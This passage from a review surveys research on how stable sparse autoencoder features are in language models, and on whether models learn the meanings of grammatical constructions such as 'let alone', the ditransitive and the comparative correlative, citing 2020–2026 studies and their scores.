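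Training on more data makes SAE features more stable, but the usual scores don't reliably show the improvement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, but only 2% of the features matched, compared with 29% at 50 million. Label scores did not rise consistently with the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, every dictionary that minimises the loss contains the same features. If several different dictionaries minimise it equally well, more data will not determine which one a run learns.

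### Comparison with random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an SAE's success depends on learning the right directions. They trained some SAEs with the dictionary directions fixed at random values and others with the encoder fixed that way. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

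These baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.79 against the SAEs' 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on label accuracy, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with one feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen version produced the best matches on reconstruction and editing. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, which is substantial in a space of thousands of dimensions. With fully frozen directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. Still, a cosine of 0.8 is above the threshold at which Paulo and Belrose call two features the same. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions also stay near their random starting points in ordinary training,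 which may be one reason the starting numbers matter so much.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the SAEs found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most common, while the top-k type found 43%. The test was severe, with 20 features active at a time in only 100 dimensions. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a labelled feature belongs to the model.

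### When the whole set changes

Even within one dictionary, the features active on a word are less steady than one might expect. A shovel is no less a shovel for being yellow, so the features that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should also fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They measured

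lost share = (features active on the bare noun but not after adjectives) / (features active on the bare noun)

The lost share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose as they added adjectives.

Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between directions is too small to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation, so the model may still be using part of the information even though it no longer shows up at that point. They conclude that one can't treat the active features as a simple list of a thing's properties.

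A constructionist might question the assumption that the features active on a noun all describe the object, and some of the instability could come from that assumption. Adding "yellow" to "a shovel" also changes the word before "shovel", from "a" to "yellow". A feature for the pattern "a [noun]" should then switch off, just as the "in the [any token]" features that Dooms and Wilhelm found should switch off after "in a". Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is the shovel" would show how many of the lost features respond to neighbouring words rather than to shovels.

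### Do features make up the meanings of words?

Holism about meaning is the view that an expression means what it does because of its relations to other expressions in the language. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Features suggest a rival picture, which Grindrod (2026) calls the feature composition view and argues against in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. On this rival view, the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly".

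Grindrod uses an analogy to answer the quickest argument that features are parts of an activation, which is that an SAE rebuilds the activation by adding them together. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns, and rebuild many words from shared columns. The columns would be parts of the printed words, but not of their meanings.

Grindrod then examines the features active on "growing" in a line from *Moby Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". In a small dictionary from 2023, only four were noticeably active: one for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for physical verbs, which seems to fire on verbs that go with parts of the body. The first carries nearly all the word's meaning, so the others add little. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar difficulty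 for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else must already pick out red things, so "coloured" adds nothing to the definition.

Features are also too specific and too numerous to be basic meanings. A dictionary of millions of features has more entries than English has words in common use, and a random sample from Gemma-2-2B included features for roofing materials and air conditioning. Grindrod concludes that features have the same status as words. Both are points in one network, and the important thing about each point is which others are near it.

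Identifying a feature by its neighbours helps with instability only up to a point. Two dictionaries could use different coordinates and still agree about a feature if it has the same neighbours in both. But if most of those neighbours are missing from the other dictionary, there is little to compare. A network also needs separate points, whereas directions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many directions between any two features. Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". That is plausible for those two, but less so for two neighbouring kinds of legal citation.

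The "growing" example fits construction grammar better than it fits the feature composition view. Constructionists count the word, its ending and a pattern linking verbs to parts of the body as constructions, and they expect a single word in a sentence to belong to several constructions at once. But this is only one example, and Grindrod chose it because so few features were active.

### Features that do recur

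Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to the sceptics, using a much larger set of training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their random start, on one layer of GPT-2. In a typical run, 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the study used dictionaries half the size of the Pythia ones and matched features only by their decoder directions.

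Removing the stable features also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although many labels still scored well. Testing for recurrence therefore reveals a failure that label scores miss.

The labels of the two groups differ in a way that matters for construction grammar. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, a language model used these words in its descriptions:

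| Word in the label | Features that recur in under 5% of runs | Features that recur in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "expression" | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The stable features include one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, one for "no longer", and one for changes of degree, especially with "the … the …". The last looks like the comparative correlative. Unstable features more often respond to fragments such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word.

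The features that reappear most reliably after retraining also have the labels that most often mention phrases and patterns. This is encouraging, but a label containing the word "construction" doesn't show that the feature has a function as well as a form. Stable features also fire more than twice as often as unstable ones, and any SAE finds common things more easily.

### Is the method at fault?

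A model may have definite features even when the dictionary is unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, though different in each run, lie in much the same region of the activation space. In an artificial test with features confined to a plane, SAEs found the plane but drew different directions within it each time. This can happen because infinitely many pairs of directions describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way, but where one does, a label for the region would be more reliable than labels for the directions.

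Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the same GPT-2 layer, the older type, which penalizes the sum of feature strengths, had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for the top-k type. Researchers can accept lower accuracy to gain stability, or they can pool the features that recur across many runs, which gave Gerasimov and colleagues a more stable dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy.

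Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical features may exist after all. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and prove that, under suitable conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of that list, starting with the most common features. Dictionaries would then be expected to differ because each recovers only part of the same list.

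The theory makes predictions that could have failed. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with mostly 0% and never more than 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, as in feature splitting, but came back in larger ones.

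Peng and colleagues and Leask and colleagues disagree about cases like the blue square. The proof that the list is unique requires the strengths of features to vary freely. A single "blue square" direction can't describe both "very blue, slightly square" and "slightly blue, very square", so separate features better describe a model that represents both. If blue and square always came at the same relative strengths, the combined feature would describe them equally well and be sparser. How freely strengths vary in real models is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the results may not carry over to the token-by-token activations that most feature labels describe.

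### Neurons instead of dictionaries

Other researchers prefer to study neurons instead of learned dictionaries. Neurons are already part of the model, so they take no extra training to find and don't depend on a dictionary's random initialization. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and disabling them removed it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons measured the output of each block of neurons instead of the neurons themselves.

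This shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each has a function we can describe. A neuron that helps with agreement may also have the mixed meanings that led researchers to SAEs. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look instead for groups of neurons that fire together. These groups steered three families of models better than SAE features did, and related groups shared some neurons. But the researcher still has to decide how many groups to look for, so the groups could split as SAE features do.

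### Units of different sizes

A flat list of concepts works badly for features because someone has to decide whether "Einstein" is its own entry or a combination of "scientist" and "Germany". Construction grammar allows both kinds of description. "Give the devil his due" is a unit with its own meaning and also an instance of the ditransitive. A constructionist would see no contradiction between a general feature in one dictionary and several specific ones in another, because they would be two levels of one network.

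This is an advantage over a flat list, but not over concepts. Concepts also have levels, since a dog is an animal, and a concept vocabulary can record them. Absorption also fits construction grammar poorly. In a network of constructions, the general pattern still applies to its familiar instances, whereas an absorbed feature fails to activate on exactly those instances. And because construction grammar allows units of every size, it could describe a random dictionary just as easily.

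Construction grammar would deserve more credit if it predicted which levels of generality appear. Researchers could search dictionaries of increasing size for features that respond to the ditransitive in general, then for features tied to "give me" or "tell me". If Peng and colleagues are right, the general feature might disappear when the specific ones appear and then return in a larger dictionary. If it never returns, the dictionary has features for familiar phrases but none for the pattern that constructionists say connects them.

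## Whether language models learn constructions as pairings of form and meaning

A construction pairs a form with a meaning, so construction labels suit a language model only if the model learns both. Suppose a model has learned that "let alone" joins two phrases after a negative, but not that it ranks them on a scale. A semantic regex could then describe everything the model has learned about the phrase, and a template with a meaning attached would describe more than the model has learned. Researchers have tested whether models learn both form and meaning, but they have tested whole models rather than dictionaries of features. Some measure the probability a model assigns to certain sentences, and others look for constructions in its activations.

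### A brief history, 2020–2024

Early studies mostly found that language models knew the form of constructions, with little sign that they knew the meaning. CxGBERT, a 2020 study by Harish Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, tested whether BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words by reading the text on both sides of them, could separate sentences that contain a given construction from sentences that don't. Copies of BERT trained with more exposure to the constructions did little better than the original, which suggested that BERT already knew them. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, interpret this result more cautiously. The constructions came from Dunn's algorithm and usually contained particular words, so the study had little bearing on open patterns such as the ditransitive.

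In 2022 Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues studied the comparative correlative ("the X-er …, the Y-er …") and found that language models recognised the pattern but couldn't use its meaning. For example, the models did not reliably pick the stronger person when told that the harder you work, the stronger you become, and that one person works harder than another.

Kyle Mahowald (2023) found that GPT-3's acceptability ratings for phrases such as "a beautiful three days", in which "a" comes before a plural, were similar to people's. Kanishka Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every such phrase from a training corpus and trained small models on the rest. The models still gave the pattern higher probability than scrambled versions of it, apparently because they had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days". Both studies tested acceptability, not whether the models had learned what the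 phrases mean.

*Constructions Are So Difficult …* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 often confused sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. In "the box was so heavy that it broke the shelf", the weight caused the damage. In "she was so happy that they won", the second clause gives the reason for the happiness. Only the first sentence depends on "so", because people say "she was happy that they won" but never "the box was heavy that it broke the shelf".

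Later work tested more models, with more natural test sentences, and found that many models do learn the meaning of some rare constructions, though much later in training than they learn the form.

### "Let alone" and its relatives

In 2025 Wesley Scivetti and colleagues tested "let alone" in a 125-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child hears. The model had learned the construction's form but showed no sign of having learned its meaning. This may be because the test sentences gave no scale for comparing the two items. In "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", for example, the colours don't indicate which crate is heavier.

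Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, therefore wrote sentences about things with an obvious order. They tested 36 models on "let alone" and added "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". A typical item begins "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and continues with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder" in place of "easier".

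Any model that knows about rocks should prefer "easier", whatever it knows about "let alone". To separate the two kinds of knowledge, the researchers repeated each item with "or" in place of the construction. They measured surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a probability and is therefore high for unexpected text:

D = surprisal of the "harder" continuation − surprisal of the "easier" continuation

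A model passes an item if D is larger after "let alone" than after "or", because the construction has then strengthened the right inference. For example, it passes if D is 2.0 after "or" and 2.6 after "let alone". Guessing would give a pass rate of 50%.

The tests of form used changes that an ordinary conjunction tolerates and these constructions don't. One was to drop the negative, as in "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". These are some of the scores, averaged over the four constructions:

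| Model | Parameters | Form (%) | Meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 95.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 99.3 | 61.7 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 99.4 | 52.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 94.6 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Nearly every model handled the form correctly, but nearly every model below about 400 million parameters failed on meaning. A few small models scored well under 50%, including Pythia-160M at 36.2%. In those models, replacing "or" with the construction usually shifted the prediction in the wrong direction.

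Model size explains only part of the differences between models. Across all 36 models, the number of parameters was the only significant predictor of the meaning score in an analysis that also included the amount of training data and the type of model. But the Ettin encoder scored 41 points higher than Pythia-410M, which is almost the same size, and Pythia-1.4B did worse than the smaller Pythia-1B, so how a model is trained must matter too.

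The researchers also followed Pythia-12B through its training. Its scores on form peaked early, while its scores on meaning rose above chance only later. The gains in meaning tended to coincide with gains in knowledge of physical relations (a correlation of 0.48). This suggests that a model needs to know something about weights and sizes before it can learn how "let alone" is used to compare them, although a correlation can't establish the order of cause and effect.

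The most informative test items are those where the construction implies something contrary to common sense. For example, "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12B shifted towards this conclusion, as expected if the construction itself conveys which rock is harder to lift. The smaller Ettin models did so much less consistently, so they seem to rely on general knowledge about rocks.

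These scores count only the direction of a shift, so 96.5% doesn't mean that Pythia-12B would state the inference if asked. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of form and meaning also differ in difficulty and draw on different parts of grammar. Even so, the gap is very wide in the small models, which shows why evidence of form can't replace evidence of meaning. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) measures form more simply, by hiding a word and checking how much probability the model gives it. On this measure BERT gives the words of "let alone" a probability of 0.999, yet it scores at chance on what the phrase means. Rozner and colleagues argue that word distributions are probably not enough to recover a whole construction.

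### Nine constructions and their shortcuts

Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, cover nine constructions with 43,000 minimal pairs. Both members of a pair open with the same sentence, and only one continuation fits the construction's meaning. They also had native speakers judge 896 of the items:

| Construction | Opening | Correct continuation | Items that most people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
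| Let alone | "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma." | "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa." | 97.3% |
| Comparative correlative | "The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma." | "The one who becomes stronger is Lisa." | 100% |
| Ditransitive | "Lisa bought Emma a gift." | "The one who received the gift is Emma." | 100% |
| Conative | "Lisa kicked at the ball." | "Whether she succeeded in kicking the ball is unclear." | 67.9% |

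The "let alone" items are harder than the ones about rocks because nothing about Lisa and Emma suggests who is harder to help. The conative items are doubtful because people often disagreed about them, so a model's low score on them means little.

Small models trained on child-sized corpora scored near chance. In the Pythia family, scores on most constructions began to improve at around 1.4 billion parameters, but scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved substantially only in the larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still failed on some constructions. Training it to follow instructions raised its scores on patterns such as the ditransitive but slightly lowered them on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

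GPT-5, released in 2025, interpreted most of the constructions correctly. The test may favour it somewhat, because a version of GPT-5 wrote the opening sentences and Oba and Sugawara used a language model to discard items whose continuations didn't fit. Most items are probably sound, though, given the human scores.

Oba and Sugawara swapped the people in each sentence to test whether models were relying on shortcuts. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model might correctly name Gianna as the one who provided it. If it still names Gianna after "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt", it is using a shortcut unrelated to the construction. In OLMo-2, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, answers were close to random early in training, then strongly biased by such shortcuts, and then gradually more accurate. A feature that seems to track who gives and who receives could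 likewise be tracking which name comes first, and swapping the names would be an easy way to check.

In the hardest test, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four of their constructions with invented ones and gave the items to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Edward Kako, people could still attach the expected kind of meaning to the pattern in sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax."

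This counts against the idea that the model's knowledge of the ditransitive is separate from its knowledge of "buy", "give" and "gift". It doesn't rule the idea out, because invented words are unfamiliar and may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to grammar. Kako's participants also answered different questions, so there is no human score on the same items.

### Constructions that look the same

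Another way to test meaning is to use two constructions with the same form. "She hammered the metal flat" is a resultative, in which the hammering makes the metal flat. "The emperor buried the scholars alive" is a depictive, in which the scholars are alive when he buries them. Both sentences have a subject, verb, object and adjective in that order.

Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used such cases in a test of natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, so guessing gives about 33%. One set of items tests whether models understand eight constructions, and a second tests whether they can tell them from lookalikes. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, set out the scores:

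| | Understanding the construction (%) | Telling it from lookalikes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |

On the first set, GPT-4o and o1 did about as well as people. On the second, o1's score fell by 44 points, compared with 7 for people. The models tended to interpret depictives as resultatives, which are more common. They had evidently learned a meaning for the form, since they applied it even where it didn't fit. But they relied too much on the form and too little on the words in its slots.

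Mackintosh and colleagues tried to fix this by training two models of about 8 billion parameters on generated examples for the eight constructions. No verb from a construction's test set appeared in its training examples. The Llama model's score rose from 57% to 66% on the first set and from 33% to 39% on the lookalikes. The Mistral model's score rose from 49% to 63% on the first set and from 36% to 37% on the lookalikes. Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 3 points on the first set and 1 point on the lookalikes.

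They conclude that the models rely on surface cues and do not acquire meanings that transfer. A less drastic explanation may be the quality of the training data. Their own check found that many training examples were trivial, with a conclusion that almost repeated the first sentence or contradicted it through a single opposite word. A model could learn to match words from such examples without learning anything about depictives. GPT-4o also scored 58% on the lookalikes in one study and 64% in the other, so small gains on this test deserve little weight.

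### What speakers avoid

Knowing a construction includes knowing where not to use it. People say "she donated the books to the library" but avoid the ditransitive "she donated the library the books", even though "give" works in both patterns and nobody teaches them the difference. Goldberg explains this by statistical preemption. Speakers keep hearing "donate" with "to" where the ditransitive would have suited the situation equally well, and they infer that "donate" can't take the ditransitive. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any pattern makes people reluctant to use it in a new one.

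In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared the two explanations in 14 models, using 120 verb-construction combinations. They subtracted the average surprisal per word of the usual version of a sentence from that of the unusual version. In a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the gap for ditransitives was 2.41 bits per word for verbs like "donate" and 0.33 for verbs like "give". A gap of 2.41 bits means that words in the unusual sentence are, on average, about a fifth as probable as those in the usual one.

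The gaps correlated with human preferences at 0.79 across 80 verbs. The human data come from 50,000 judgements comparing two versions of a sentence, so the models match people's sense of which version is better, not only which sentences are right or wrong. Even GPT-2 small reached 0.61, and the largest LLaMA-2 reached 0.83.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative to the unusual pattern with 20 that do not, matching the two groups for overall frequency. Entrenchment alone would produce similar gaps in both groups. The LLaMA-2 model's average gap was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 bits for the others, which favours preemption.

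They then changed the frequencies by training GPT-2 small further on new sentences. Tripling the usual pattern for ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits, and tripling the unusual pattern narrowed it by 0.29 bits. The gap hardly changed for control verbs. Guo and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, in which established forms suppress competing ones. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the original training data already favoured the usual forms and so weakened the effect of new sentences with the unusual pattern.

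The study is good evidence that models track competition between patterns, but weaker evidence about meaning. Preemption requires that two patterns could have served the same purpose, and the study used how often each verb occurs in each pattern as a stand-in for this. A model could learn these frequencies without representing that both patterns describe a transfer.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tests invented words and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. English adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid" don't go before a noun, so "the asleep cat" sounds wrong while "the sleeping cat" is fine. Earlier experiments found that people extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same kind. Bonial and colleagues report that even the largest models they tested do not extend it.

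The same models did handle coercion, in which a construction changes the meaning of a word that doesn't quite fit, as when "drank the bottle" refers to the contents. Larger models also handled it with invented words. Bonial and colleagues attribute the contrast to the available evidence, since a mismatched word appears in the text for the model to interpret, but a combination that speakers avoid does not.

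The two studies are compatible, because a model can learn from many examples that "donate" avoids the ditransitive and still have no general rule to apply to a new word. When a feature is described as a template, the restrictions on its slot might therefore be correct for familiar fillers and wrong for new ones. The coercion results are more encouraging for construction labels, because "drank the bottle" requires the pattern to contribute a meaning that the noun lacks.

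### Constructions in the activations

Behaviour alone does not show how a model represents what it has learned. In *Meaning-infused grammar*, Rakshit and Goldberg (2025) examined the activations of Pythia-1.4B on 5,000 sentence pairs, each made up of a ditransitive and a version with "to". People had rated which version of each pair they preferred and how strongly. Rakshit and Goldberg sorted the sentences into five tiers, from those that clearly suit their construction, such as "Maria asked him some questions", to those that would work equally well in the other construction.

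They averaged each sentence's activations into one point and measured how far apart the two constructions were within each tier. One of their measures was energy distance:

(energy distance)² = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within group 1) − (average distance within group 2)

This measure is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. At nearly every layer, the constructions were furthest apart in the top tier and closest in the bottom tier. A second measure, which has a maximum of about 0.69, reached about 0.6 in the top tier. The same ordering held in other Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

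This result partly connects the two senses of "gradient", since the better people judge an example to be, the more distinctive its activations are. But the tiers also differ in vocabulary. In the top tier, the ditransitives are sentences that people prefer as ditransitives, often with a pronoun as recipient, while the sentences with "to" have other verbs and recipients. The two groups would therefore be further apart in that tier even if the model represented only words. Comparing the two versions of the same sentence within each tier would remove most of this difference in vocabulary. Another reason to doubt that the ordering depends on much understanding is that it appears even in Pythia-70M, which performs at chance on the meaning of "let alone".

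Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, used probes to locate constructions in BERT's 12 layers. They took 800 sentences from fiction, 200 each for the ditransitive, the resultative, the caused-motion construction ("he pushed the cart into the garage") and the way construction ("he fought his way to the top"). The clusters for the four constructions were most distinct at layer 4. Probe accuracy was at chance (25%) at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 onward, whether the probes were applied to the subject, the verb or the object.

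A probe that scores 90% shows that the activations differ between the four sets of sentences, but not that the difference is the construction. Liu and Wu found their sentences with search patterns. The pattern for one construction required the word "way", and in one of the two corpora, the pattern for another required a pronoun after the verb. BERT mixes information from all the words in a sentence, so a probe on the subject could succeed by detecting "way". A classifier given only the list of words in each sentence would be a useful baseline, but the study doesn't report one.

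The score at layer 1 is also strange, because the object in the way construction is always the word "way", so a probe that merely recognised this word should do better than chance. The rise at layer 2 may therefore reflect the measurement as well as BERT. As with any probe, success wouldn't show that BERT uses the information. It also wouldn't show that BERT has connected the patterns with meanings, since the four constructions differ in form and a probe could separate them by form alone.

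### Constructions that humans don't have

Most of these experiments start with a construction that linguists already accept and test whether a model knows it. Dunn and Eida (2025) argue in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* that such tests suffer from confirmation bias, because they can never reveal constructions that a model has and people lack. To demonstrate the problem, they collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary clause types, such as the passive, and looked for divisions within each type that no linguist would recognise.

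In their first experiment, Dunn and Eida invented names such as "the Reverted Focus construction". They gave GPT-4 one example and six sentences of the same clause type, and asked which three belonged to the construction. GPT-4 almost always chose three, though every answer was arbitrary. Its groupings were 90–95% consistent across examples and invented names. Dunn and Eida conclude that GPT-4 was sorting by constructions of its own.

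The consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing what random sorting would produce, which the paper doesn't report. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs, and 100 prompts with six sentences each include at most 1,500 of them. Few pairs would appear twice under the same invented name, so GPT-4 would have few chances to be inconsistent. The finding that GPT-4 will sort sentences by a construction that doesn't exist is sounder, and it should worry anyone who asks a language model whether a feature's examples share a construction.

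The second experiment used activations from Pythia-1.4B. A probe distinguished the real clause types with F1 scores of 0.88–0.93. Dunn and Eida then used an algorithm to split each type into two clusters based on the activations, and trained probes to recognise the clusters. These probes scored 0.94–0.99, higher than the probe for the real clause types. "He bought a gatehouse" and "he bought a postcard" fell into different clusters, although the linguists saw no grammatical difference between them.

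High scores are almost inevitable here because the algorithm separates the activations with a flat boundary, and a linear probe is trained to find a flat boundary in the same activations. The probe would probably succeed with any strong difference among the sentences, including differences unrelated to grammar. Linguists normally fix their categories before looking at a model, so their false hypotheses would not have this advantage. The experiment shows that a high probe score doesn't prove the existence of a construction, but not that Pythia has constructions unknown to people.

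Dunn and Eida's more general complaint still holds despite these objections. A test built from minimal pairs can confirm only the patterns its designers thought to include. Dunn and Eida call for methods that map a model's grammar without assuming an analysis, and SAEs are one candidate. But the bias could return if researchers label features by matching them against a ready-made list of constructions. Adding plausible but false templates to the list would show how often a feature seems to fit a construction by chance.

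### Extrapolation from context

To explain the mixture of successes and failures, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial propose that the prompt directs a model to relevant patterns from its training, which the model then extends to the case at hand. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can answer 12 because the examples point to familiar addition with one added to the sum. They reject both the view that models only repeat likely word sequences and the view that models reason as people do.

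Language models can also learn new pairings of form and meaning from a prompt. In one experiment, researchers taught GPT-4o an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity, with a definition and a single example. GPT-4o then recognised that a meeting where everyone is "winking at a bunch of chips" is probably a poor use of time. The idiom kept its meaning despite the changed wording, much as "spill the beans" does in "the beans that Nathan spilled". Because the idiom was invented, no feature learned in training could have represented it as a unit, so some form–meaning pairings may exist only while the model is processing a particular prompt.

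This reading predicts that models will do well with patterns that are common in their training data and badly with rare or unfamiliar ones, especially when a common pattern has the same form. The confusion of depictives with resultatives and the drop in performance on invented words both fit this prediction. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which introduced the idea, says that the evidence against it would be a model that still correctly applies what it knows when the test rules out any help from training patterns. Such a test is hard to design because almost any sentence resembles something in a large corpus.

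Construction labels may still suit models that extrapolate poorly, because constructionists think that people, too, learn patterns from frequent examples and extend them by similarity. On their account, a child says "Mommy made me mad" long before anything like "the dog barked me awake". The disagreement is over how far the patterns extend. If models stay close to familiar examples, their internal units may resemble "give me [something]" more than the fully open ditransitive, and labels should be no more general than tests with unusual fillers support.

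### Which failures depend on size or age

Model size affects some results much more than others. It hardly affects how well models learn form, since Pythia-70M did about as well as Pythia-12B on the form of "let alone" and related constructions. The correlation between models' and people's judgments of which verbs suit the ditransitive rises smoothly with size, from 0.52 for Pythia-160M to 0.78 for Pythia-12B. Most small models don't learn the meanings of rare constructions, and performance on these meanings improves much less evenly with size.

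Other failures persisted in the largest models these researchers tested, but several of those models date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 in Zhou and colleagues' study and GPT-4o and o1 in *Beyond Memorization*. Current models would probably do better on the lookalikes, given GPT-5's results on CxMP and the progress of AI since then, though none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The difficulty with avoiding unattested patterns is a more recent finding, from June 2026, and Bonial and colleagues attribute it to the absence of evidence in text, which a larger model wouldn't necessarily overcome.

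The failures of small models matter because researchers still train many of their dictionaries on such models. Much of the evidence on how features split, recur and respond to single tokens comes from GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. All three have learned the form of "let alone" almost perfectly, but they score between 36% and 62% on the meaning of its family of constructions. A feature for "let alone" in any of them would probably capture the form but little of the meaning that Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor described. Because that result would reflect the limits of those models, a fair test of whether features pair form with meaning has to start with a model that has learned the meaning, such as Pythia-12B.

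## Whether constructions appear as single features or across many

A language model can represent a construction without having a feature for it. Probes can separate ditransitives from other sentence patterns, but a probe uses the whole activation, so its success doesn't show whether one feature or hundreds encode the difference. Some researchers have therefore searched SAE dictionaries for features that match known grammatical phenomena. Others have traced how a model combines several words into a larger pattern.

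### Matching features to textbook phenomena

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for features matching 145 phenomena, 99 English and 46 Chinese, taken from linguistics textbooks. The phenomena range from past tense and negative prefixes to cleft sentences ("it was Anna who called"), metaphor and politeness.

They built 50 minimal pairs for each phenomenon. They wrote five by hand, had language models extend the set, and corrected the results. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon, and the other is changed as little as possible to remove it. For example, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which removes the linking verb "be".

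A feature counts as on in a sentence if its strength reaches the feature's median over the whole dataset. Jing and colleagues then compute two probabilities:

sufficiency = P(on in the original, given that it is off in the edited sentence)

necessity = P(off in the edited sentence, given that it is on in the original)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

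This score is low if either probability is low. Suppose a feature is on in five of the 50 originals and in none of the edited sentences. Its necessity is 1, but its sufficiency is 0.1, so it scores 0.18. It might respond to "was a nurse" and ignore most other linking verbs.

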